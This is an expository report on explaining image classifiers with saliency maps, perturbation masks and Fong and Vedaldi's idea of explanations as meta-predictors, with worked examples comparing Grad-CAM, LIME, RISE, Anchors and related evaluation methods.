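# Perturbation masks and meta-predictors as explanations of image classifiers

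## Saliency maps and how masks perturb an image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and scores each class on a fixed list, such as breeds of dog or kinds of vehicle. Most classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks, which learn millions of numerical weights from labelled photographs. Reading these weights does not reveal why a network classified a particular photograph as "golden retriever". A saliency map gives a partial explanation. It is the same size as the image and gives each pixel or region a value for how much it matters to the classifier's output. Researchers usually display it as a coloured overlay, or heatmap.

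One way to make a saliency map is to edit the image and see how the classifier's output changes. If blurring a dog's face sharply lowers the score for "golden retriever", the face mattered to that score. A perturbation mask records which pixels an edit keeps and which it removes, and an algorithm can search for the mask whose edit has the largest effect. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, generalized this practice by defining an explanation as a rule that predicts how a classifier will respond to certain inputs. They called such a rule a meta-predictor. Because its predictions can be wrong, one can measure how good an explanation is by testing them.

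### Scores and gradients

A colour image $x$ assigns three numbers (red, green and blue) to every pixel $u$ of a grid. The classifier turns these numbers, layer by layer, into one raw score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. A last step, the softmax, converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which one can read as probabilities:

$$P_c(x) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp S_k(x)}$$

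The literature uses "score" for both quantities, and $f_c(x)$ below can stand for either. The difference sometimes matters. Suppose the raw scores for dog, cat and fox are 5, 3 and 1. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If an edit then lowers the cat's raw score from 3 to 1 and leaves the other two unchanged, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.965, although the edit added no evidence of a dog. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used raw scores for this reason when they generated images to represent a class. Among mask methods, Fong and Vedaldi lowered the softmax probability, while Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, used the raw score.

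The gradient of a score with respect to the pixels, written $\nabla f_c(x)$, holds one number for every colour value in the image. Each number is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. Back-propagation, the procedure that also drives the training of networks, computes all of these numbers in a single pass from the output back to the input. Close to a given image $x_0$ the gradient yields a linear approximation of the classifier:

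$$f_c(x) \approx f_c(x_0) + \langle \nabla f_c(x_0),\, x - x_0 \rangle$$

The approximation holds only for small changes. Removing a dog's head from a photograph is a large change, which is one reason to test such edits directly.

### Five methods for comparison

Papers on masks compare their results with a handful of older or simpler methods, and five of them come up again and again.

The gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues assigns each pixel its largest absolute gradient across the three colour channels. A small change to a pixel with a high value would change the score a lot. The map takes one backward pass to compute, but Fong (2020) observes in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* that it is often noisy.

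Sliding occlusion needs no gradient. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability dropped sharply and "tennis ball" became the most probable label.

Grad-CAM looks inside the network. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid that shows where one learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get a weight $\alpha_k$, add up the weighted maps of the last convolutional layer and set negative values to zero:

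$$L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

For the widely used network VGG16, the result is a grid of only 14 × 14 cells, which has to be stretched to cover the whole image.

LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), grey out random subsets of them and record the classifier's output for each edited image. They then fit a linear model with few non-zero weights to these outputs, counting edited images more heavily the closer they are to the original. The model's weights show which patches raise the classifier's score for the class. They note that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain why a classifier labels every sepia-toned picture "retro". The same limit applies to any method that only shows and hides regions.

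RISE averages over random masks. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw grids of 7 × 7 random zeros and ones, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image, shift them by a random amount and multiply the image by each resulting mask $M_i$. With $N$ masks, the importance of pixel $u$ is

$$R(u) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(u)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(u)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $\mathbb{E}[M(u)]$ is the average mask value at $u$. If the masks held only zeros and ones, this would be the mean score over all the trials in which the pixel was visible; the smooth enlargement turns it into a weighted mean. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for another common network, ResNet50, so the method is slow.

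### The mask and the three replacements

A mask $m$ assigns each pixel $u$ a value $m(u)$ from 0 to 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it. This convention varies between papers. Fong's thesis, for example, describes the 2017 masks with 1 as full removal.

Removing a pixel cannot mean leaving nothing there, because the classifier expects a number at every position. The perturbation operator $\Phi(x; m)$ is the rule that settles what goes in, and the score of the edited image is $f_c(\Phi(x; m))$. Fong and Vedaldi considered three kinds of replacement. The first two mix the original pixel with something else:

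$$\text{constant:}\quad \Phi(x;m)(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\mu$$

$$\text{noise:}\quad \Phi(x;m)(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\eta(u)$$

Here $\mu$ is an average colour and $\eta(u)$ is random Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each pixel. For a pixel with brightness 200, an average of 120 and a mask value of 0.25, the constant rule gives 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 120 = 140.

The third replacement is blur. The formula printed in the 2017 paper makes the blur strongest where $m$ is 1, which is the reverse of the other two. The 2019 paper by Fong and colleagues has a version that agrees with them:

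$$\text{blur:}\quad \Phi(x;m)(u) = \frac{\sum_v g_{\sigma(u)}(u-v)\,x(v)}{\sum_v g_{\sigma(u)}(u-v)}, \qquad \sigma(u) = \sigma_{\max}\,(1-m(u))$$

The weight $g_\sigma(d) = \exp(-\|d\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ falls off with distance, so each new pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours, with the nearest weighted most. The width $\sigma(u)$ sets how far the averaging reaches. It is zero where $m(u) = 1$, which leaves the pixel unchanged, and largest where $m(u) = 0$. In 2017 Fong and Vedaldi set the maximum width to 10 pixels, enough to blur a photograph heavily, so a mask value of 0.25 gives a width of 7.5. An intermediate mask value therefore produces a weaker blur, whereas under the constant rule it produces a partial fade.

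Mask values between zero and one let an algorithm improve the mask in small steps, which a mask of only zeros and ones would not allow. To do this, the algorithm computes the gradient of the score with respect to the mask, just as it can with respect to the pixels. But intermediate values also create a very large space of possible edits. Some of these are artefacts, patterns that change the output by triggering a quirk of the network without removing any evidence.

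Several of the methods above are special cases of this operator. Zeiler and Fergus's grey square is a mask with a square of zeros and a constant replacement. LIME's masks follow the outlines of superpixels and also use grey as the replacement. RISE multiplies the image by the mask, which is the constant rule with $\mu = 0$, so hidden regions fade to black. An algorithm searches for the optimised masks, whereas the older methods fix their masks in advance or draw them at random.

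### Measuring a saliency map

Comparisons of saliency maps mainly measure how well a map agrees with what people see in the picture and how well it agrees with the classifier's behaviour.

The pointing game belongs to the first kind. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it. A map for a class scores a hit if its highest point lies on an object of that class, as marked by human annotators, or within 15 pixels of one. Accuracy is the proportion of hits, averaged over the classes. On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of everyday photographs, a baseline that always points at the centre of the image scored 69.5%, and the paper's best method scored 80.0% with VGG16. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so much of a good score on this collection requires no knowledge of the classifier. On COCO, whose pictures are more crowded,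 the centre baseline scored only 27.7% and the same method 49.6%.

Petsiuk and colleagues objected to scoring saliency maps against human annotations. If a classifier recognised cars partly by the road beneath them, a map that correctly marked the road would lose points, because the annotation encloses only the car. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore proposed two curves that need no annotation.

The deletion curve starts from the full image. A program ranks the pixels by their value in the saliency map, sets them to zero in batches, most important first, and records the class probability after each batch. The area under the resulting curve is the deletion score. A low area is good, since removing the pixels that matter should make the probability fall early. An invented example with two maps of the same image shows the arithmetic:

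| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, map A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probability, map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.225 for map A and 0.5125 for map B. Map A does better because the first quarter of its pixels held most of what the classifier relied on.

The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most important first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues start from a blurred copy because when sharp pixels appear on a plain canvas, the shape of the restored region can itself act as evidence. For example, the classifier may mistake an oval patch for a balloon. Blurring the canvas reduces this effect. They use a different replacement in the deletion test because blurring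 a tiny region hides little, since a good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings.

On ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which most of these networks learned their classes, they reported the following averages for ResNet50:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
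| Sliding occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |

The gaps are small, and the deletion test blackens pixels much as RISE does, so the ranking may depend partly on what replaces the deleted pixels.

### Maps that look right

A saliency map can look right without explaining the classifier. For years most researchers judged the maps mainly by eye, checking, for example, whether a map outlined the dog in a picture of a dog. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an edge detector, which uses no classifier and no training data, and its output looked strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They then replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer, until nothing the networks had learned was left. The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed, but the maps from Guided Backprop, a popular variant of the gradient map with cleaner outlines, stayed almost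 the same, so they could hardly be describing what the network had learned.

The scope of that verdict is debatable. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the failures may come from the experiments' tasks more than from the saliency methods. But they did not defend judging maps by eye, and they called evaluation beyond visual inspection a fundamental challenge. The concern remains in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of saliency maps in mammography that includes as a control a map marking small spots that stand out from the surrounding tissue. That map uses no classifier, so anything it has in common with a saliency method's map may come from the image alone.

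Maps that all look plausible can also contradict one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of importance. They trace many such disagreements to choices users rarely see, such as the reference used to replace a missing feature. The heatmaps alone do not show whether two maps differ because one is wrong or because they measure different things.

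Editing the image can settle at least some cases. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, a heatmap from the method that introduced the pointing game highlighted the rear bumper of a truck. When they perturbed a box around the bumper, the probability of the truck class rose from 0.717 to 0.850. Perturbing a box placed according to their own mask made it fall substantially. Strictly speaking, this result did not refute the heatmap, because the heatmap came with no stated prediction about either edit. A mask found by searching for the edit that lowers the score does come with such a prediction, and anyone who can run the classifier can check it.

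## Explanations as rules that predict a classifier's response

The idea that an explanation should predict a classifier's output predates the mask methods. Fong and Vedaldi credit it to Ryan Turner, who proposed a "model explanation system" in 2015. *A Model Explanation System* (Turner, 2016) extended it and applied it to credit records and photographs of faces.

### Turner's true-or-false statements

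Turner's motivating case is a classifier that watches credit card transactions for fraud. An alert goes to a human analyst, who wants to know why this particular transaction set it off. Turner's answer is a short statement about the input that is either true or false, such as "spending in country X reached $1,700 today". The classifier $f$ outputs 1 for an alert and 0 otherwise, and a statement $E$ likewise takes the value 1 where it is true and 0 where it is false. From a fixed pool $\mathcal{E}$ of statements simple enough to show an analyst, the system picks the one with the highest score:

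$$E^*(x) = \underset{E \in \mathcal{E}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ S(E) \ \text{ subject to } E(x) = 1, \qquad S(E) = P(E=1 \mid f=1) - P(E=1 \mid f=0)$$

The condition $E(x)=1$ means the statement must be true of the input being explained. The probabilities are computed over other inputs, drawn from a distribution $p(x)$ that the user must supply.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transactions trigger an alert. The statement about spending $1,700 in country X is true of 80 of these and of 90 of the other 900, so it scores 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. "The customer used the card today" is true of all 100 alerts but also of 810 other transactions, so it scores only 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10. Turner's "null explanation", which is true of every input, scores 1 − 1 = 0. If the pool contained the classifier's own decision rule, that rule would score 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum. In general, $S(E)$ is proportional to the covariance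 of $E$ and $f$, so a statement scores well only if it tends to be true when the classifier raises an alert and false when it does not.

The system runs the classifier on sampled inputs and counts the results, without using its internals. With Turner's settings, this took 129,099 samples from each side of the decision, enough to come within 0.025 of the best score in the pool with 95% confidence.

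On a German data set of loan applicants, 99% of the explanations used the applicant's credit history or checking account status. The best statement, that the applicant had no checking account, scored 0.491, and the other three scored between 0.244 and 0.275. Yet when Turner restricted the classifier to those two features, it disagreed with the full version on 22.4% of the test cases, so a few statements can explain nearly every individual decision without reproducing the classifier well.

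The face example comes closer to a saliency map. Turner's classifier distinguished seven politicians, and each rule in the pool compared a weighted sum of the image's components with a threshold. The best rule for a photograph of Colin Powell scored 0.865. Its weights, drawn as an image, highlighted the dark shading on one side of his chin and under one eye. Many of the training photographs of Powell were lit from his right, so the classifier had probably learned something about the lighting as well as the face.

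### Robins and rotations

Turner's statements explain why one input got its label. Fong and Vedaldi allowed any rule $Q$ about a classifier's responses, including rules that compare its responses to two images. Their running example is a classifier that outputs +1 for a photograph of a robin and −1 for anything else. The most obvious rule about it is

$$Q_1(x; f):\quad x \in \mathcal{X}_c \Leftrightarrow f(x) = +1$$

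where $\mathcal{X}_c$ is the set of all robin images. No real classifier obeys this rule everywhere, so Fong and Vedaldi measure its faithfulness by its expected error:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \delta_{Q_1(x;f)}\big]$$

The indicator $\delta_{Q_1}$ is 1 where the rule holds and 0 where it fails, so $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the share of images on which the rule fails, which is the classifier's ordinary error rate. If the classifier gets 4 images in 100 wrong, $\mathcal{L}_1$ is 0.04. The rule is easy to understand and may be very accurate, but it is informative only to someone who did not know that the classifier was meant to find robins.

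A rule about rotation is more informative:

$$Q_2(x, x'; f):\quad x \sim_{\text{rot}} x' \Rightarrow f(x) = f(x'), \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \delta_{Q_2(x,x';f)} \mid x \sim_{\text{rot}} x'\big]$$

Here $x \sim_{\text{rot}} x'$ means that one image is a rotated copy of the other. We can estimate the error by rotating some photographs and counting how often the label changes. This doesn't require knowing what the photographs show, and a classifier that was wrong about every bird could still obey $Q_2$ perfectly. The condition after the vertical bar is needed because an "if–then" rule counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, and two photographs drawn at random are almost never rotations of each other. Without the condition, every classifier would appear to be rotation-invariant.

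Few classifiers ignore every rotation, so Fong and Vedaldi add a limit $\theta$ on the angle:

$$Q_3(x, x'; f, \theta):\quad x \sim_{\theta} x' \Rightarrow f(x) = f(x')$$

where $x \sim_\theta x'$ allows rotations of up to $\theta$. If the rule holds for 30 degrees it also holds for 10, and at zero degrees it holds trivially, because it compares an image with itself. The useful explanation is therefore the one with the largest angle at which the rule still works. Taken literally, $Q_3$ has a flaw that Fong and Vedaldi point out in a footnote: a classifier whose answer never changed under a 10-degree turn would not change under nine such turns either, which add up to 90 degrees. They suggest reading the rule as a claim that the output changes slowly, or measuring the angle from an object's normal upright position.

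### Choosing a rule by its errors

Once a rule has a measurable error, a computer can search for good rules. Fong and Vedaldi write the search as a standard problem in machine learning, regularised empirical risk minimisation:

$$Q^* = \underset{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \Big[\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(Q, x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(Q) \,\Big]$$

$\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of candidate rules, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are sample inputs drawn from $p(x)$. The loss $\ell(Q, x_i)$ penalises a mismatch between the rule's prediction for $x_i$ and the classifier's response to it. The average loss over the samples is the empirical risk, which estimates the expected error. The regulariser $\mathcal{R}(Q)$ adds a penalty that depends only on the rule, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the errors.

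Fong and Vedaldi give the regulariser two goals. It should help the rule hold beyond the $n$ samples, since a complicated enough rule could simply memorise the classifier's $n$ responses and fail on the next image. It should also favour simple rules, which are "hopefully" easier to interpret. But simplicity does not separate one angle from another in $Q_3$, and error alone would always favour zero degrees. For that rule they set $\mathcal{R} = -\theta$, which rewards larger angles and so makes the regulariser favour informative rules as well. With some invented error rates, the trade-off looks like this:

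| Largest angle allowed | 0° | 10° | 30° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the rule | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Total with λ = 0.002 | 0.00 | −0.01 | **−0.02** | 0.12 |
| Total with λ = 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.26 | **−0.60** |

The selected rule is the one with the lowest total. This is the 30-degree rule when $\lambda$ is small and the 90-degree rule when $\lambda$ is larger, even though the 90-degree rule fails 30% of the time. The selected rule is not very informative unless its error is reported with it.

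The "meta" in "meta-predictor" means only that the rule predicts another predictor's behaviour. If the classifier labels a robin as a bicycle, a rule that predicted "bicycle" was right. Fong and Vedaldi also use the term "meta-learning", but not in its usual sense of training a system to learn new tasks quickly. In their framework, an explanation is "learned" when an optimisation chooses it from the pool by how well it fits the responses of a fixed classifier. Those responses can come from many images, as in the rotation example, or from variations of a single image. The second case gives a local explanation, such as a linear approximation based on the gradient or a mask from the deletion or preservation game. A mask optimised for one photograph is therefore learned even though nobody trained a network to produce it. A masker network learns from many images, but each mask it outputs still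 applies to only one.

### The prediction behind a mask

A mask becomes a meta-predictor only once someone states how the edit it describes should affect the classifier's output. For Fong, the mask picks out the regions that most affect the decision, so deleting them would make the classifier err. Blurring the entire photograph would also make it err, but would not show which regions matter. The penalty on the size of the deleted region rules this out, so it serves the same purpose as the reward for larger angles in $Q_3$.

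One mask can stand for several different predictions. If a mask blurs a dog's face, the narrowest prediction is that this exact blur lowers the score for "dog", which a single run of the classifier can confirm. A broader prediction is that hiding the face in any way would lower the score. An even broader one is that the classifier relies on faces in other photographs of dogs.

Fong and Vedaldi tested some of the broader predictions. They smoothed their masks, thresholded them into plain shapes, and used them to edit 5,000 ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and a constant colour. The classifier's scores fell quickly with all three replacements, which is good evidence that the masks did not depend on one exact edit. They also noticed that their masks for animals seemed to cover faces more than feet, and tested this on 3,558 images from 76 animal classes with marked eyes and feet. In every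 class, the masks on average removed more around the eyes than around the feet, though the difference was large for tigers and slight for bison. This second test measured the masks, not the classifier's output, so it supports a conclusion about the classifier only if the individual masks are right.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that this kind of testing should be the norm, and that an explanation should come with a specific hypothesis and a statement of what one would observe if it were false. Saliency maps were one of their two cautionary cases, and they counted Fong and Vedaldi's masks among the methods that build on intuition. That is a little harsh on a paper that defines explanations by their prediction errors, but the definition does not solve another problem they raised, which is that saliency maps may do little to help people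 predict a network's output. In one experiment they cite, the maps did not help people predict the answers of a network that answers questions about images, and in another they helped only slightly with predicting a network's output for new images. A mask can imply a correct prediction about one edit without helping its viewer predict anything else.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a direct test of whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's behavior. The observer sees a language model's answer, with or without the model's explanation, and predicts its answers to related questions. The test compares how accurate the predictions are in the two cases. A rule like $Q_1$ would not improve the predictions of an observer who already knows what the classifier is for.

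### How the inputs and the pool affect the score

A rule's error is an average over inputs, so it changes when the inputs change. Suppose the bank in the fraud example serves mostly people who travel to country X, and 540 of the 900 harmless transactions now meet the $1,700 condition. The statement's score then drops from 0.70 to 0.20, although neither the statement nor the classifier has changed.

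Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, found the same effect in real data. They measured "consistency", the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction. Using census records and a classifier that predicts income, they created two populations with different shares of high earners and compared four explanation methods. Anchors, which produces if–then rules, was the most consistent method in one population (0.934), while SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, was the most consistent in the other (0.885). Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, rebuilt a model's predictions from its explanations and compared them with the originals on unseen data. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, which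 chart a model's average response to one feature, when the features were independent, but better on real data sets with dependent features. Anyone ranking explanation methods therefore needs to specify which data the ranking applies to.

Everyday photographs may also fail to separate a true rule from a false one. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) describes a classifier meant to tell cows from camels that responds only to the background, meadow or desert. On ordinary photographs, the rules "it outputs camel when the image contains a camel" and "it outputs camel when the image contains a desert" would both predict its output well. The two rules predict different outputs for a photograph of a cow in a desert, but such images are rare in most collections, so someone has to look for them or make them. This is a strong argument for testing explanations on edited images.

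The pool of rules matters as much as the inputs. Turner's system counts a rule as simple enough if it is in the pool, and has no other measure of simplicity. A search can return only the best rule in the pool, so a low score may mean that the pool was too narrow rather than that the classifier is inexplicable.

A pool of rules can also be so large that nobody can check them. Dasgupta and colleagues tried a method that explains a classifier's verdict on a film review by highlighting every word in the review. By their definition this method is perfectly consistent, because only identical reviews share an explanation. But no explanation occurred twice in their sample, so they had nothing to compare and their estimate came out at 0.0. They proved that when all explanations are distinct, no finite sample can distinguish a perfectly faithful method from one whose faithfulness is only 0.5. Saliency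 masks have a similar problem, since almost every photograph gets its own mask. To test a mask, a researcher has to edit the photograph to create more inputs to which the mask applies.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) separates the choices behind any faithfulness score into which inputs to compare, how to judge the model's response to them, and how to combine the judgements into one number. $\mathcal{L}_2$, for instance, compares pairs of rotated photographs, checks whether their labels are equal, and averages the results. Two scores that differ in any of these choices can disagree even if both are calculated correctly.

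### Anchors: rules with a minimum precision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, gave each rule an explicit guarantee. An anchor is a set of conditions $A$ that hold for the input $x$ and almost always fix the prediction, whatever happens to the rest of the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D(z \mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{f(x) = f(z)}\big] \ge \tau, \qquad A(x) = 1$$

$D(z \mid A)$ is a distribution of altered inputs $z$ in which the conditions still hold. The expectation is the anchor's precision, the share of these inputs that get the same prediction as $x$. Ribeiro and colleagues required at least 95%. In a film review containing "not bad", those two words can be an anchor for the prediction "positive". The algorithm starts with no conditions, adds one at a time, and keeps sampling altered inputs until a candidate meets the threshold with sufficient statistical confidence. Among the candidates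 that do, it picks the one with the widest coverage, the share of inputs to which a rule applies. Coverage matters because a rule that repeats every detail of $x$ is always a valid anchor but applies to almost no other input.

Precision and Turner's score can rank the same statements in opposite orders. In the first fraud example, the $1,700 statement is true of 170 transactions, 80 of which are alerts, so its precision over that population is 47%, while its score is 0.70. A statement that is true of 10 alerts and no other transactions has a precision of 100% and a score of 0.10. Turner's score suits an analyst who wants to know what sets alerts apart in general, while precision suits someone who wants to rely on the rule the next time it applies.

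In a study with 26 people who had taken or were taking a machine learning course, participants predicted a classifier's output for new cases and could answer "I don't know". On the census data, 54.8% of their predictions were correct without explanations, 68.3% after one LIME explanation and 100% after one anchor. They made predictions for 43.1% of the cases with the anchor and 89.2% with LIME, because they could tell when the anchor did not apply. After a second explanation on the same data, accuracy was slightly higher with LIME (89.9%) than with anchors (87.4%).

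For photographs, an anchor is a set of superpixels kept in place while another image replaces the rest of the picture. One anchor for "beagle" covered parts of a dog, and the network still predicted "beagle" with over 90% confidence when those parts appeared under water, in the sky or on a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues call these pictures "quite unrealistic" and say that image anchors give some insight but do not allow comparisons between images. The 95% guarantee applies to these composite pictures and does not extend to ordinary photographs.

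### Hypothesis tests: a limit on false discoveries

*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) tests which regions are important to a classifier's output. For each region, the null hypothesis is roughly that the output is no higher than one would expect if uninformative content replaced the region. When a program tests hundreds of regions, some will pass by chance, so the user sets a ceiling on the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of these false positives among the regions reported.

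The more thorough test replaces a region many times and counts how often the edited image scores at least as high as the original. If that happens in 3 of 100 trials, the p-value is (1 + 3)/(1 + 100), or about 0.04. Generating hundreds of realistic replacements for every region is slow, so the test used for photographs needs only one replacement per region. If a region does not matter, replacing it should raise the score about as often as it lowers it, so the number of large rises gives an estimate of how many large falls are due to chance. With 40 falls and 5 rises beyond some threshold, the estimated rate of chance results among the falls is (1 + 5)/40 = 0.15, which would satisfy a ceiling of 0.2. The mathematical guarantee requires independent tests, but in simulations with that ceiling the actual rate never exceeded 0.212.

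Burns and colleagues applied the quick test to 50 ImageNet photographs, filling each region with imagery from a generative network. The test selected 72 of 222 hand-drawn boxes. In a photograph of two impalas, it selected only the right one, whereas LIME selected only the left. Replacing the left impala lowered the probability of "impala" from 0.904 to 0.898, and replacing the right one lowered it to 0.307. LIME had highlighted an animal that the classifier hardly used, and a person looking at its map would have had no reason to doubt it.

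Burns and colleagues make two objections to Fong and Vedaldi's masks. First, blurred or noisy images lie outside the distribution the classifier was trained on, so its response to them is hard to interpret. Second, a search for the region with the largest effect tends to exaggerate that region's importance. The second objection does not apply to a prediction about one exact edit, because the drop in the classifier's score is measured directly, but it does apply to any claim that the region would matter as much under other edits. Burns and colleagues avoid this exaggeration by fixing the candidate boxes in advance, but their method therefore cannot find a region that nobody proposed.

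Burns and colleagues' own method still depends on the replacement content. In a photograph of an airship, it selected a patch of empty sky as well as the airship. The generative network had filled the patch with something unrealistic, and the probability of "airship" fell from 0.970 to 0.811. They found this fault by looking at the edited image. The ceiling on false discoveries doesn't protect against a bad replacement, because it only limits errors due to chance.

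## How the choice of local question shapes the map

A local explanation covers only variations of one image, but there are many ways to vary an image, such as changing each pixel slightly, fading pixels towards black, or removing several regions at once. These choices lead to different saliency maps for the same prediction, and all of them can be correct.

A picture of four pixels, each with a single brightness value, is enough to show this. Let the classifier be linear, so that its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

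$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4, \qquad w = (3,\ 1,\ -2,\ 0.5), \qquad x = (1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 2)$$

The score is 3 + 0 − 2 + 1 = 2.

### Small changes to each pixel

Suppose we change every pixel $i$ of an image $x_0$ by a small amount $\delta_i$. If $f$ is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

$$f(x_0 + \delta) = f(x_0) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_0)\,\delta_i + \text{terms in } \delta_i\delta_j \text{ and higher}$$

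The higher-order terms shrink much faster than the changes, so for very small changes we can drop them. This leaves the linear approximation from the start of the report, and the gradient map shows its coefficients.

For the linear classifier, $\partial f/\partial x_i = w_i$, so the gradient is (3, 1, −2, 0.5). The approximation is exact here even for large changes, but the gradient does not depend on the image, so a completely black image would get the same map.

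Two papers that share an author, Vedaldi, drew opposite lessons from the linear classifier. Simonyan and colleagues used it to motivate the gradient map, because the size of each weight shows how important that pixel is for the class. Fong and Vedaldi used it as a counterexample, because a map that is the same for every image cannot show what mattered in a particular one. Both observations are true, since the weights describe the classifier, while a saliency map is supposed to describe the classifier's response to one image. A neural network's gradient varies between images, but Fong and Vedaldi think the problem persists in a weaker form. They suggest that it may explain why gradient maps often respond strongly in places with no obvious information.

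### Fading each pixel

Fong and Vedaldi's alternative is to vary a mask instead of the pixel values. If the edit multiplies the image by $m$, the score becomes $f(x \odot m)$, and the untouched image corresponds to $m = (1, \dots, 1)$. The chain rule gives the effect of a slight change in one mask value:

$$\frac{\partial f(x \odot m)}{\partial m_i}\bigg|_{m=1} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\; x_i$$

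This is "gradient times input", which in the example is (3, 0, −2, 1). Pixel 2 drops to zero because it is already black, so fading cannot change it. Pixel 4 has the smallest weight but the largest brightness, and it now has the second-largest positive value.

The four values add up to 2, the score of the image. As Sarpong and Commey point out, gradient times input has this property only for linear classifiers. For $f(x) = x_1x_2$ at $x = (1, 1)$, each pixel gets the value 1, so the map adds up to 2 although the score is only 1. Removing either pixel takes away the whole score, and each pixel gets the whole score as its value.

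The zero for pixel 2 also depends on fading to black. If pixels faded to a brightness of 1 instead, each value would be $w_i(x_i - 1)$, and the map would be (0, −1, 0, 0.5). Pixel 1, the most important pixel in the first two maps, is now zero because it already has the replacement brightness. Similarly, a classifier might recognise a crow partly by its black feathers, but a map based on fading to black would be zero wherever the feathers are perfectly black.

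### The deletion and preservation games

A slight fade is still a small change. To study full removal, Fong and Vedaldi let an algorithm search over whole masks. In the deletion game it looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse:

$$m^* = \underset{m}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \lambda\|1-m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

The term $\|1-m\|_1$ adds up how much of each pixel the mask removes, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for removing one whole pixel. In practice, the method also smooths the mask and shifts the image slightly at random.

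With the linear classifier and replacement by zero, the objective splits into one term per pixel:

$$\lambda\|1-m\|_1 + f(x \odot m) = \sum_i \big[\lambda(1-m_i) + w_ix_i\,m_i\big]$$

Keeping pixel $i$ adds $w_ix_i$ to the objective and removing it adds $\lambda$, so the best mask removes exactly the pixels for which $w_ix_i$ exceeds $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.8$ these are pixels 1 and 4, and the score falls from 2 to −2. At $\lambda = 1.5$ the mask removes only pixel 1, and the score falls to −1. Pixel 3 always stays, because removing it would raise the score. In this simple case the deletion mask is gradient times input with a threshold at $\lambda$.

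In the preservation game, the algorithm looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is gone:

$$m^* = \underset{m}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \lambda\|m\|_1 - f_c(\Phi(x;m))$$

Keeping pixel $i$ now adds $w_ix_i$ to the score and $\lambda$ to the penalty, so the best mask keeps the pixels for which $w_ix_i$ exceeds $\lambda$. The deletion mask removes these same pixels, because each pixel contributes the same amount to a linear classifier's score regardless of the other pixels' values.

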